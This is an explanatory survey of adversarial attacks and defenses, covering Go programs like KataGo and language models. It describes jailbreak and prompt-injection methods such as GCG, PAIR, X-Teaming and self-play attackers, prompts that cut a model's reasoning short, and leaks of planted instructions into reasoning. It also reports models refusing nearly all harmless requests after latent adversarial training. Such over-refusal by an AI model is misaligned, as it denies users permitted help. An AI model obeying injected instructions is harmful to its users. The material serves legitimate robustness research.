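Defenses against altered observations are designed for attackers that can change each input by at most ε. An opponent in a game can make any legal move, and it can change its strategy whenever the defender improves. In experiments by Gleave and colleagues, a simulated runner learned to get past one blocker that lay on the ground, but then lost to the next blocker.

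Tseng and colleagues asked whether a far more capable agent would do better. They chose KataGo, the Go program that Wang and colleagues had beaten by capturing large rings of its stones (the cyclic attack). Go seemed a promising game for building a robust agent because KataGo plays at a superhuman level and an attacker can only place a stone or pass. In a two-player zero-sum game, a perfect player is also robust, so robustness need not reduce playing strength. Defending against the cyclic attack was an obvious first goal, since a beginner can learn to do it from a short explanation.

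### Three definitions of robustness

A Go program has no ε to test against, so Tseng and colleagues defined robustness in three other ways.

A program is *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill could not do substantially better by taking over some of its decisions. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, so the person does not have to foresee the program's blunders. The person gets no hindsight, since that would reveal the answer, and must find the better move consistently and on purpose, not by luck. KataGo fails this test under the cyclic attack, because an amateur who took over shortly before the end would capture the block of stones inside the ring.

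A program's *training-compute robustness* at a chosen p is the least computation needed to produce an opponent that wins at least a fraction 1 − p of games against it, without using more computation per move than the program does. Experiments give only an upper limit, because nobody can try every way of training an attacker. At p = 0.5, any program's robustness is at most 100% of its training compute, because repeating its training produces an equal opponent, which wins half the games. An attacker who has the weights can copy them without any training, so the measure is informative only for attackers with less access.

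*Inference-compute robustness* is how fast the program's win rate against an attacker rises as the program searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how fast its win rate rises against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed.

Human robustness is also a fairly good standard for prompt injection, which has no natural ε either. A competent human assistant would not forward someone's mailbox because of an instruction on a web page. The standard is less useful for more plausible injections, since people fall for phishing too.

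### Hand-written positions

KataGo's creator, David Wu, had already started on a defense. Since December 2022, some of KataGo's self-play games have started from hand-written positions that contain rings. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first, and their share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring.

According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games. The December 2023 network never lost to that attacker in Tseng and colleagues' tests.

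Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the December 2023 network. One of them started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' attacker that had not yet learned to exploit rings. It found an unrelated weakness, the gift attack, which works like this:

1. The attacker places groups inside KataGo's territory that ought to die, and sets up a particular shape beside them.
2. KataGo offers the attacker two stones there, for no benefit, and the attacker captures them.
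3. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid.
4. The attacker uses the extra move to save its group, and the score swings sharply.

The network's input marks moves forbidden by the repetition rule, but the rule hardly ever changes the best move, so self-play probably includes too few exceptions for the network to learn from. Training on rings does not seem to have caused the weakness, because Wu found that older networks misjudge the same positions.

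The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, and training it took 6% as much compute as training KataGo. It is hard for people to copy. In the annotated games on the team's web page *Positional adversarial training*, a Go expert on the team carried out the attack at one visit per move, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

Another attacker, retrained from one that already knew how to capture rings, won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Wu then added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, this cyclic attack's win rate had dropped to 3%, and the gift attack lost all of about 200 test games at 512 visits.

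Tseng and colleagues responded with a third attacker, which builds bigger rings. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Training it took 9% of the compute used to train KataGo, including the earlier attackers it was developed from. But the final stage took only 293 GPU-days (days on one V100 chip), or 0.7% of KataGo's compute, which is the more relevant figure for someone who already has an earlier attacker.

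The bigger ring was also easier for a person to copy. The team's expert had needed more than 20 attempts to win with the previous cyclic attack at 512 visits, but won on the third attempt with the bigger ring at 4,096 visits. The expert was more practiced by then, which may explain some of the difference.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Hand-written positions cover only the attacks that people know about, and they made up a tiny part of KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process and used many more adversarial games. They started with the 2022 network, which had no training on rings, and repeated two steps nine times:

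1. Freeze the attacker and train KataGo, with 18% of its games against the attacker and 82% against itself, until its results stop improving.
2. Freeze KataGo and train the attacker, until it wins most of its games or has used up its compute.

KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against each attacker it trained with, and it kept beating earlier attackers. It rarely won every game, which is odd for a superhuman program facing opponents that amateurs can beat. The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker, since the 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final version.

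No version of KataGo trained against the ninth attacker, so we can use it to test the final version. The attacker won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, after training with 26% of the compute used to train that version.

An outsider would not have the attackers from the earlier rounds, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers without them. Both also used rings. One gets KataGo to build its ring with bamboo joints, which are pairs of stones that normally connect very reliably. At the end, the attacker threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects it, which fills one of the ring's own last liberties, and the attacker captures the whole ring. The other attacker passes on its first few moves. *Iterated adversarial training* shows its games but offers only guesses about why passing helps.

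These two attackers won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore gave KataGo some protection. But the ninth attacker still won often at much higher visit counts, so the other two must have missed weaknesses. The amount of training an attacker needs is hard to predict. Wang and colleagues' original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a working strategy, so an attacker that has stopped improving is weak evidence that the defense is sound.

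### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

The third defense was a transformer program that Tseng and colleagues had trained by self-play, without adversarial games. The original attacker rarely beat it, but a retrained attacker won 78% of games when the program used 65,536 visits, a level at which the team estimates that it is superhuman. The team's page *Vision transformer* reports that the program won two of three games against professionals at that setting.

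Two other results suggest that the type of network does not cause the vulnerability. A small convolutional program that the team trained in the same way for comparison was also highly vulnerable to the retrained attacker, so the flaw was not specific to transformers. The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11 × 11 board, where the whole position should have been easier to process at once.

Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that alternating the two significantly reduced the success rate of the cyclic attack, which was 70.44% before the change. Tseng and colleagues note that this network was still vulnerable and was tested on a set of positions from the original attack. An attacker retrained against the new network would be a harder test.

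| Defended program | Adversarial share of training games | New attack | Wins by the new attack | Attacker's compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Under 1% | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Under 1% | Retrained cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Under 1% | Bigger ring | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 18% | Ninth attacker | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
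| After nine rounds | 18% | Bamboo joints | 81% at 512 | 5% |
| Transformer | None | Retrained cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

*Compute includes the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from*

The last figure is so high because the transformer program was trained for only 563 GPU-days. Training the original attacker had taken about four times as much. Retraining that attacker against the transformer took another 409 GPU-days, about as much as retraining it against KataGo.

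### Learning the variation but not the idea

Tseng and colleagues write that a person who can beat one cyclic attack can almost certainly beat them all, but the defended networks seem to learn each kind of ring more or less separately. Over the nine rounds, the attackers mainly changed the group inside the ring, from a small living group to a very large one and later to a diamond of four stones. These changes were often enough for the attacker to start winning again.

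Wu explains the difficulty in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group is safe if it has two real eyes, which are enclosed points that the opponent cannot fill. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four corners around it. This works for ordinary groups but can fail for groups that form a ring, whose apparently false eyes can be real. Because rings are so rare in self-play, the network judges them by what it has learned from ordinary groups and gets them wrong.

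People make this mistake too, but they usually understand once someone explains it. KataGo can learn only from examples, and no set of examples covers every case. The right move depends on how many liberties each group has, which liberties they share, how big the eyes are and how many groups are fighting at once. Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But an attacker that finds even one kind of position KataGo still misjudges can steer every game toward it.

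Some evidence suggests that the networks learn more than individual positions. KataGo needed several hundred million training steps before the original attack largely stopped working, but it overcame the next cyclic attack faster. Its earlier training on rings may have helped, and so may the increased share of hand-written positions.

Developers of language models have had similar trouble with training on known attacks. MetaSecAlign resisted the fixed injections in its developers' tests but not the search that Nasr and colleagues adapted to it. The cause may be different, though. A developer can explain the general idea to a language model in words, such as "ignore any instructions in the documents you read", but can't do this with KataGo. Some of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke did roughly this and barely slowed an adaptive attacker, so language models also fail to apply the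 idea reliably, even when told it.

### Why attacks cost more than defenses

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training KataGo to resist them took 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. In the fourth round, the ratio was about 150 to 1.

A defender that trains against a frozen attacker faces the same strategy in every game, and its frequent early losses quickly show it what to fix. The attacker has to find a new strategy that works against a program that has just learned to beat its old one, and when it almost never wins, it has little to learn from. In the fourth round, the attacker won only 3% to 5% of games against KataGo at 64 visits. It began to improve quickly only after the team reduced KataGo to 4 visits and then raised the number in steps. Raising it takes much more compute, because the compute needed for KataGo's moves roughly doubles each time the number of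 visits doubles.

Tseng and colleagues think they could have saved about 420 GPU-days in the fourth round by starting with low visit counts. The attacker that found the gift attack also wasted part of its training dragging games out to the move limit. At one point, 59% of its games ended that way, and the team had to score those games as worse than an ordinary loss to stop it.

The ratio of 18 to 1 helps defenders less than it may seem to, because they have to train the attacker as well. A developer who wants a robust program must find the attacks before anyone else does, and search again after every fix, while an outsider needs only one attack that works. The amount of training required also limits the quality of the defense. In three of the nine rounds, the attacker remained weak against KataGo at 16 or more visits, so the next version of KataGo probably learned little from it.

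Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo's networks up to May 2024. KataGo's update log lists a larger series of networks from that month and a still larger one from April 2026. The game-analysis service AI Sensei reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo has also released a transformer design. These networks are much stronger, but greater strength did not protect the earlier ones, and Tseng and colleagues' own transformer was vulnerable. Wu attributes KataGo's progress on rings to added examples and says that the underlying research problem is "still unsolved".

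### One language model in both roles

Developers of language models often work in alternating steps as well. They find jailbreaks that work on a fixed model, train the model to resist them, and start again. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train both sides at once. In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both attacker and defender. Each round of training works as follows:

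1. The program draws a batch of requests, half of them harmful and half harmless but similar in form.
2. As attacker, the model rewrites half of each kind. It disguises the harmful requests and makes the harmless ones look suspicious.
3. As defender, the model answers all the requests. In both roles it reasons in writing first, but neither role receives the other's reasoning.
4. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
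5. The defender earns reward for harmless answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward for the same outcome is the opposite.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the shared network on both roles.

The harmless requests are necessary because a defender trained only on harmful ones could win by refusing everything. The attacker also receives a small reward for preserving the intent of the original request, and both roles receive a small reward for following the required format.

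Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the game

min over π_A, max over π_D of E[r(y_A, y_D)]

where the attacker's policy π_A produces a prompt y_A, the defender's policy π_D produces an answer y_D, and r is the judge's score. A harmful answer scores −1, a safe answer scores between 0 and 1, and a refusal scores 0. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, the defender answers every possible prompt safely.

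To prove this, suppose the two policies are at equilibrium but the defender would give a harmful answer to even one prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the score at −1. An attacker at equilibrium does at least that well, so the score must already be −1. But the defender could raise it to 0 by refusing everything, so the two policies are not at equilibrium.

This argument resembles the one that self-play should make a Go program unexploitable, and it has a similar gap. Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one. The theorem's game also omits the small rewards for format and intent. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as approximate limits on which policies are allowed, in which case the guarantee covers only attackers that stay within those limits. "Safe" means only that the judge accepts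 the answer, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker that can fool the judge.

Another gap in the proof is that it treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, while language models usually sample their answers at random. For such a model, the proof shows only that the average score on each prompt is not negative. A defender that answered some unusual prompt harmfully 40% of the time, scoring −1, and scored 1 the rest of the time would average 0.2 and could still satisfy the equilibrium conditions.

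### What the training achieved

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. To test whether the changing attacker mattered, they also trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks. They included ordinary conversations in both kinds of training to maintain the models' general quality. These results are for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B.

| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam |
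|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak (disguised requests) | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Harmful answers, WildGuardTest (disguised requests) | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Harmful answers, "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Answers preferred to GPT-4o's, AlpacaEval 2 | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

On most of the safety tests, Self-RedTeam did better than training against fixed attacks, without refusing many more harmless requests. The largest gain, on WildJailbreak, may be slightly overstated because the training requests came from the same collection as that test. Including ordinary conversations in the training made the safety gain smaller. Without them, harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell further, to 27.2%, but only 21.0% of the model's answers were preferred to GPT-4o's.

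During training, the defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100%, but the finished 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to more than a third of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. Like KataGo after each of the nine rounds, it could withstand the attacker it had trained with but not all others.

Liu and colleagues also tried three attack methods that adjust their prompts to the victim. Against the same model, the success rate of PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewording the prompt, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The rate for AutoDAN, an automated search, fell from 17.0% to 10.5%. The rate for X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns of conversation, fell from 76% to 66%. The X-Teaming test used 50 harmful tasks, so the drop amounts to five tasks and could be due to chance.

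All three are general-purpose methods. In Go, the defended programs also did well against existing attackers, but failed when Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against the finished programs. The equivalent test for Self-RedTeam would be to use reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, and it would probably be much harder to pass.

Liu and colleagues' experiments used much less compute than those in Go. Each took two to four hours on four H200 chips, and generating the attacks increased training time by less than half. A jailbreak attacker writes one prompt and gets its result immediately, whereas an attacker in Go has to plan hundreds of moves against a program that searches. But the experiments may also have needed little compute because the search for attacks was not very thorough.

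### Other ways to find and fix weaknesses

Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a larger and more varied collection of attacks, and Self-RedTeam, by Liu and colleagues, offers some evidence that a changing opponent makes attacks more varied. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, and the prompts were less predictable to the original model. But the attacker and defender share one network, so they may also share blind spots, as KataGo's two sides did when neither played to form a ring.

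A population of strategies could help with that. One method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a list of strategies, finds the mixture that is hardest to exploit, trains a new strategy to beat that mixture, and adds it to the list. In rock-paper-scissors, a list that starts with rock gains paper and then scissors, and the best mixture of all three cannot be exploited. Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO might discover the cyclic attack by itself, but they did not test this. PSRO would still have to train a strong attacker at every step, which was the compute-intensive part of their nine rounds.

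AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II, trained against a population of strategies. Czempin and Gleave studied this approach in 2022 as a way to make agents less exploitable. For language models, Liu and colleagues point to *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and others, 2025), which applies population-based training to prompt injection.

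Latent adversarial training attacks the network's internal activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another, instead of its input. A program finds the change to these numbers that does the most harm and applies it, and the network learns to behave well anyway. Gradients work much better on activations than on text because activations, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. A single change may also stand in for many prompts that nobody has thought of. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose the method as a way to generate attacks for Go with less computation.

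As a serious side effect, the method has made language models refuse many harmless requests. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, it nearly eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. With Self-RedTeam, both models still answered about 95%. The method may cause these refusals because some of its perturbations match no real prompt, so the model learns to be cautious about inputs it could never receive. However, Liu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and gentler settings might have led to fewer refusals.

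Tseng and colleagues' last proposal is a defense that keeps changing while it is in use. Every attacker in their experiments trained against a frozen victim for thousands of games. A victim that learned from its repeated losses would change while the attacker was still training. Wu made such changes to KataGo by hand over months, and they stopped the attacks that Tseng and colleagues had reported. Automatic updates would do little to protect KataGo, because anyone can download a copy and train against it in private. They suit a company that runs its language model on its own servers, because an attacker has to send every attempt to the company.

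## Whether larger models, deeper search and longer reasoning help

Most of the defenses so far require special training or extra software. Developers also hope that robustness will come with general ability, which would take less work. They can make a model more capable by building a bigger network, letting a game program search more positions before each move, or letting a language model reason longer before it answers. Search and reasoning both use inference-time compute, which is computation done while the finished model is playing or answering. The three methods have differed considerably in how well they protect against attacks.

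### Deeper search in Go

The cleanest measurements come from Go, because a tester can set KataGo's search to any number of visits without changing anything else. The attacker always used 600 visits per move in these games.

| KataGo network | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 | 65,536 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 82% | 72% |
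| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | – | – |
| May 2024 | Bigger ring | – | 75% | 56% | – | – |
| After nine rounds of adversarial training | Ninth attacker | – | 59% | 42% | – | – |
| After nine rounds | Bamboo joints | 81% | 4% | – | – | – |
| After nine rounds | Early passing | 91% | 5% | – | – | – |

*Share of games won by the attacker, by KataGo's visits per move*

More search helped KataGo against every attacker, but by very different amounts. The original cyclic attack, which captures large rings of KataGo's stones, still won 72% of games at ten million visits. It won 82% at the next highest setting, but Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of the two, so the drop could be due to chance. Ten million visits is far more search than normal. It takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search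 in its matches against professionals.

When KataGo searched eight times as many positions, the bamboo-joint attack's win rate fell from 81% to 4%. But search had not removed the network's weakness to rings, since the ninth attacker won 59% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues found that extra search helped the defended networks less against the strongest attackers than against copies of the same networks whose search was held fixed. By the same measure, the networks did fairly well against the bamboo-joint and gift attacks.

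Search also protects KataGo indirectly by increasing the compute needed to develop attacks. Raising KataGo from 256 to 1,024 visits slightly more than quadrupled the compute that the bamboo-joint attack needed. However, the attacker needs this extra compute only during training, while the defender has to run the extra search in every game it plays.

### Why more search finds the trap so late

KataGo's search relies on its network to propose moves and evaluate positions. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the search tends to explore the moves that threaten the ring very little, and the network gives the wrong estimate for most positions leading to the capture. The search reliably corrects the error only when it reaches the capture itself.

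Extra search adds little depth, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each player has three plausible moves per turn and the search examines all of them. Looking d moves ahead then takes 3ᵈ positions, so 4,096 visits reach about eight moves ahead and ten million reach about fifteen. KataGo's real search is selective and goes much deeper along lines that the network favors, but those mostly exclude the lines that end in the capture of its ring. In the game that Wang and colleagues' expert analyzed, the attacker took more than a hundred moves to complete the encirclement.

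This would explain why the win rate falls, but slowly. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo evaluated decisive positions more accurately when it searched more, and concluded that search is useful but will not make an agent fully robust by itself.

### Longer reasoning before an answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack. They let o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models, reason for longer, without training them on the attacks or telling them what kind of attack to expect.

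Many of their tests used arithmetic. The model received a problem and a marked passage that it had been told to ignore, and the attacker could write anything in that passage. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. These goals are artificial, but they make an attack's success unambiguous.

One attack filled the passage with many wrongly answered problems, exploiting a language model's tendency to continue a pattern. Another used a language model that had up to 25 tries and learned from its failures. In most of these tests, stronger attackers succeeded more often, but the success rate of an attacker of fixed strength fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. Sometimes the rate rose first, because the attacker wanted the model to give the right answer multiplied by seven, and with very little reasoning the model couldn't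 work that out even when it was fooled.

The same happened with prompt injection. The model had to answer a question using a web page in which the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word. With enough reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings.

For requests for harmful help, however, an attacking language model that could freely reword the forbidden request succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the task. Much of the requested information has both harmless and harmful uses, and the attacker usually began by removing the signs of bad intent. The model could then answer the reworded request without breaking its rules, but the grader still compared the answer with the original request and counted the attack as a success.

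That explanation is plausible, but for one version of the test, which reworded requests in the past tense, the team offered it only after seeing that extra reasoning did not help. A fairer test would have people sort the requests into clear and ambiguous ones beforehand and then check whether reasoning helps only with the clear ones.

Results with human attackers were more mixed. Longer reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts they needed per success, which is useful but falls far short of stopping them. Forty people tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between were nearly the same, at 15.6 to 16.8. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time when reused at the lowest level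 and 19% of the time at the highest.

An attacker can also target a language model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool, though o1-preview resisted the prompt much better. Developers can watch for this attack, since an unusually short chain of reasoning is easy to detect. An opponent cannot shorten KataGo's search in this way, because the software sets its number of visits.

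### When the attacker can read the reasoning

OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from users, but people who run an open-weight model can read all of it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) considered both cases in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, which tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the reasoning directly. When a model reached the limit, the program cut off its reasoning and prompted it for a final answer. If a model was about to stop early, the program prompted it to continue.

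The open models behaved much like OpenAI's when judged by their final answers. QwQ-32B resisted about 35% of prompt injections with a limit of 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with a limit of 16,000. Its success at keeping a secret in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed. The injection tests included an explicit instruction to ignore commands in the data, and longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to notice and follow that instruction.

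The result reversed when Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning instead of the answer for the attacker's content. By this measure, the 14-billion-parameter R1-Qwen model resisted about 90% of injections with 100 tokens of reasoning but less than 20% with 16,000.

They offer a simple argument for why this should happen. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something it should not, then the probability of at least one leak in L tokens is at least

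1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p = 0.0001, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000, and it can only grow with length.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A password that appears once in visible reasoning has leaked, even if the final answer refuses to reveal it. But a planted instruction that appears in the reasoning does no harm if the model then ignores it, so the drop from 90% to 20% overstates the danger for an ordinary chatbot. The drop is more worrying for agents that use tools while they reason, because an unwanted tool call has an effect even if the final answer is fine. Wu and colleagues demonstrate this on a small scale, and point out that attackers can sometimes get a model to reproduce reasoning its developer meant to hide.

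### Reasoning builds on robustness that is already there

Longer reasoning helped much less against adversarial images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on photographs that other researchers had perturbed to fool Google's Bard. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning.

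McDonald and colleagues explain this with their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). A model can use extra computation to follow an instruction such as "ignore the text in the image" only if it can still understand the image and the instruction while under attack. Training on similar attacked data gives it that ability. The hypothesis therefore predicts that inference-time compute helps most where a model is already fairly robust.

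Part of this has been tested on three related models that accept both images and text but had received different amounts of adversarial training. Each model had to describe a photograph containing an insulting sentence, while a white-box PGD attack adjusted the pixels to make it repeat the insult. The attacker's loss measures how far the attack is from succeeding, so a higher loss means a more robust model.

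| Model | Adversarial training | Attacker's loss, plain request | Attacker's loss, with a warning to ignore the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE | Image encoder only | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2 | Image encoder and instruction training | 12.4 | 21.1 |

*After 300 steps of the attack; averages of two runs*

The warning greatly helped the most robust model, had no clear effect on the middle one and may have made the weakest one worse. This test varied the instruction, not the length of the reasoning. In another test, McDonald and colleagues gave a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters more tokens to identify objects in the perturbed Bard photographs. The longer reasoning helped little at first, but it helped considerably after they retrained the model's image encoder on attacked pictures.

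One photograph showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. The original model's reasoning mentioned it four times but described it as absent, and the model got the answer wrong. It had plenty of room for longer reasoning, but it started from a false description of the picture.

### Whether search and reasoning fail alike

The weevil and KataGo's rings suggest a common explanation, although it is an inference from separate experiments and none of these teams tested it. Search and reasoning both call the same network repeatedly. Extra calls can correct scattered mistakes, but they mostly repeat a mistake that the network makes every time, as KataGo does with rings.

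The Go results fit the RICH hypothesis in one respect. In each of the nine rounds of adversarial training, the new version of KataGo could still lose to the attacker it had trained against when it searched extremely few positions, but it usually won with 16 or more visits. Training had taught the network part of the defense, and a little search was enough for the rest. The undefended network, without this training, still lost most of its games at ten million visits. However, the defended and undefended networks faced different attackers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

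Search and reasoning also check for errors differently. When a search reaches the end of a line of play, the rules of Go determine the result, regardless of the network's evaluation. A language model's reasoning has no such external check unless the model can run code or check a fact. However, a language model can restate its instructions and compare its draft answer with them, which KataGo cannot do. This may be why reasoning worked so well on the arithmetic problems, where the instruction was clear and the model could already follow it.

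Researchers could test this explanation directly by measuring how much reasoning a language model needs to overcome a known, specific blind spot, before and after a little training on similar cases. If the explanation is right, reasoning should help much more after the training.

### Larger language models

Of the three, model size has the most evidence. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of their tests turned the models into classifiers that decided, for instance, whether an email was spam or which of two answers was less harmful. An attack added a string of tokens to the text and succeeded if it changed a correct classification to an incorrect one. With classifiers, researchers don't have to judge whether a model's output is harmful, and counting only the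 cases the model originally got right keeps a weak model's ordinary mistakes from being counted as successful attacks.

Without safety training, model size had no reliable effect on robustness. When the task was classifying film reviews, the GCG attack, which uses gradients to choose tokens, succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was judging which of two words was longer, size made no difference.

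Larger Qwen2.5 chatbots refused harmful requests more reliably under attack. But these models had already received safety training, so their results don't show the effect of size alone.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reviews earlier work on jailbreaks and also finds no consistent effect of model size. One study found that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack by hand as size increased from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Another found no relation between size and vulnerability within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. A third found that larger models were easier to jailbreak with long lists of harmful examples, because they learn faster from examples in the prompt.

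In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues made 200 new attacks on the current model and trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, so they learned more from each example. But each round took more computation for a larger model, enough that the larger models needed more computation in total.

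Size also affected how well the protection from adversarial training carried over to new attacks. The training attacks put the adversarial string at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues moved it to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones gained it more slowly or stopped improving. With the string at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. KataGo had a similar difficulty when attackers changed the shape of the ring. The language results suggest that a larger network can generalize only somewhat further.

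### When both sides double their compute

Howe and colleagues also compared the cost of attacking with the cost of defending. For each model, they measured how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the results lie roughly on a straight line, which means that

A = c · Dˢ

where D is the defender's compute, A is the compute the attacker needs, and c and s are constants. The slope s determines who gains when both sides spend more. If s is 1, doubling D doubles A, and an attacker who also doubles its compute is back where it started. Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 for every model they studied.

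They don't give a single value, so take s = 0.5 purely as an illustration. When the defender doubles its compute, the attacker needs only √2, or about 1.4 times as much as before. If the attacker has doubled its compute too, it now has 1.4 times what it needs. The surplus grows with every further doubling:

| Doublings by each side | Attack compute needed | Attack compute available | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
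| 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 times |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 32 times |

*Multiples of the starting amounts, with an illustrative slope of 0.5*

To hold the attacker's success rate at 2%, the defender would have to quadruple its compute each time the attacker doubled its own, which favors the attacker. The success rate rises smoothly with the attacker's compute. If the odds of success rose in direct proportion to that compute, an attacker with 32 times the amount needed for a 2% success rate would succeed about 40% of the time.

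This comparison covers how fast each side's compute grows, not which side needs more. The developer runs adversarial training once and protects the model on every input, while the attacker's figure is the compute needed to attack one input. Someone who wants a thousand different answers may have to run the attack a thousand times.

Larger models help the defender by raising c, so the attacker needs more compute for the same D. If a bigger model raised c tenfold in the example, the attacker would catch up after about seven doublings. The defender could stay ahead only by building ever larger models. Howe and colleagues conclude that defense might have the advantage in the long run if the trend with model size continues, but that is a big assumption.

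Canale reanalyzed their data on Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, and registered the method before looking at the outcome. The compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large thus needs about four times as much compute for adversarial training. Its original training takes ten times as much compute, since the Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of text. The compute for adversarial training therefore falls by more than half relative to that for original training.

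That is encouraging, but the training recipe varied with model size, and the models faced the same type of attack in training and testing. Canale also shows why extrapolating from small models can be too optimistic. Suppose the total effort of fixing a model has two parts, and grows with relative size n as

100 · n^0.5 + n^1.2

At n = 1 the first part dominates, and the total grows roughly as n to the power 0.5. The local exponent rises to about 0.9 at n = 1,000 and to 1.2 at n = 1,000,000, where effort grows faster than model size. Measurements on small models would not have revealed the second part. Canale makes no claim about which pattern today's leading models follow.

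### What it costs to break a model

A success rate after ten tries doesn't account for the computation each try takes, and one attack may need a hundred times as much per try as another. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore plots the share of successful attacks against the average number of arithmetic operations spent on each request, and calls the result a risk-compute curve. One useful number from the curve is the compute at which half of the attacks have succeeded.

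Researchers used Qwen2.5 models of different sizes to compare GCG, the rewording attack PAIR, and an attack that disguises the request with one of eight prewritten templates.

| Model size | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
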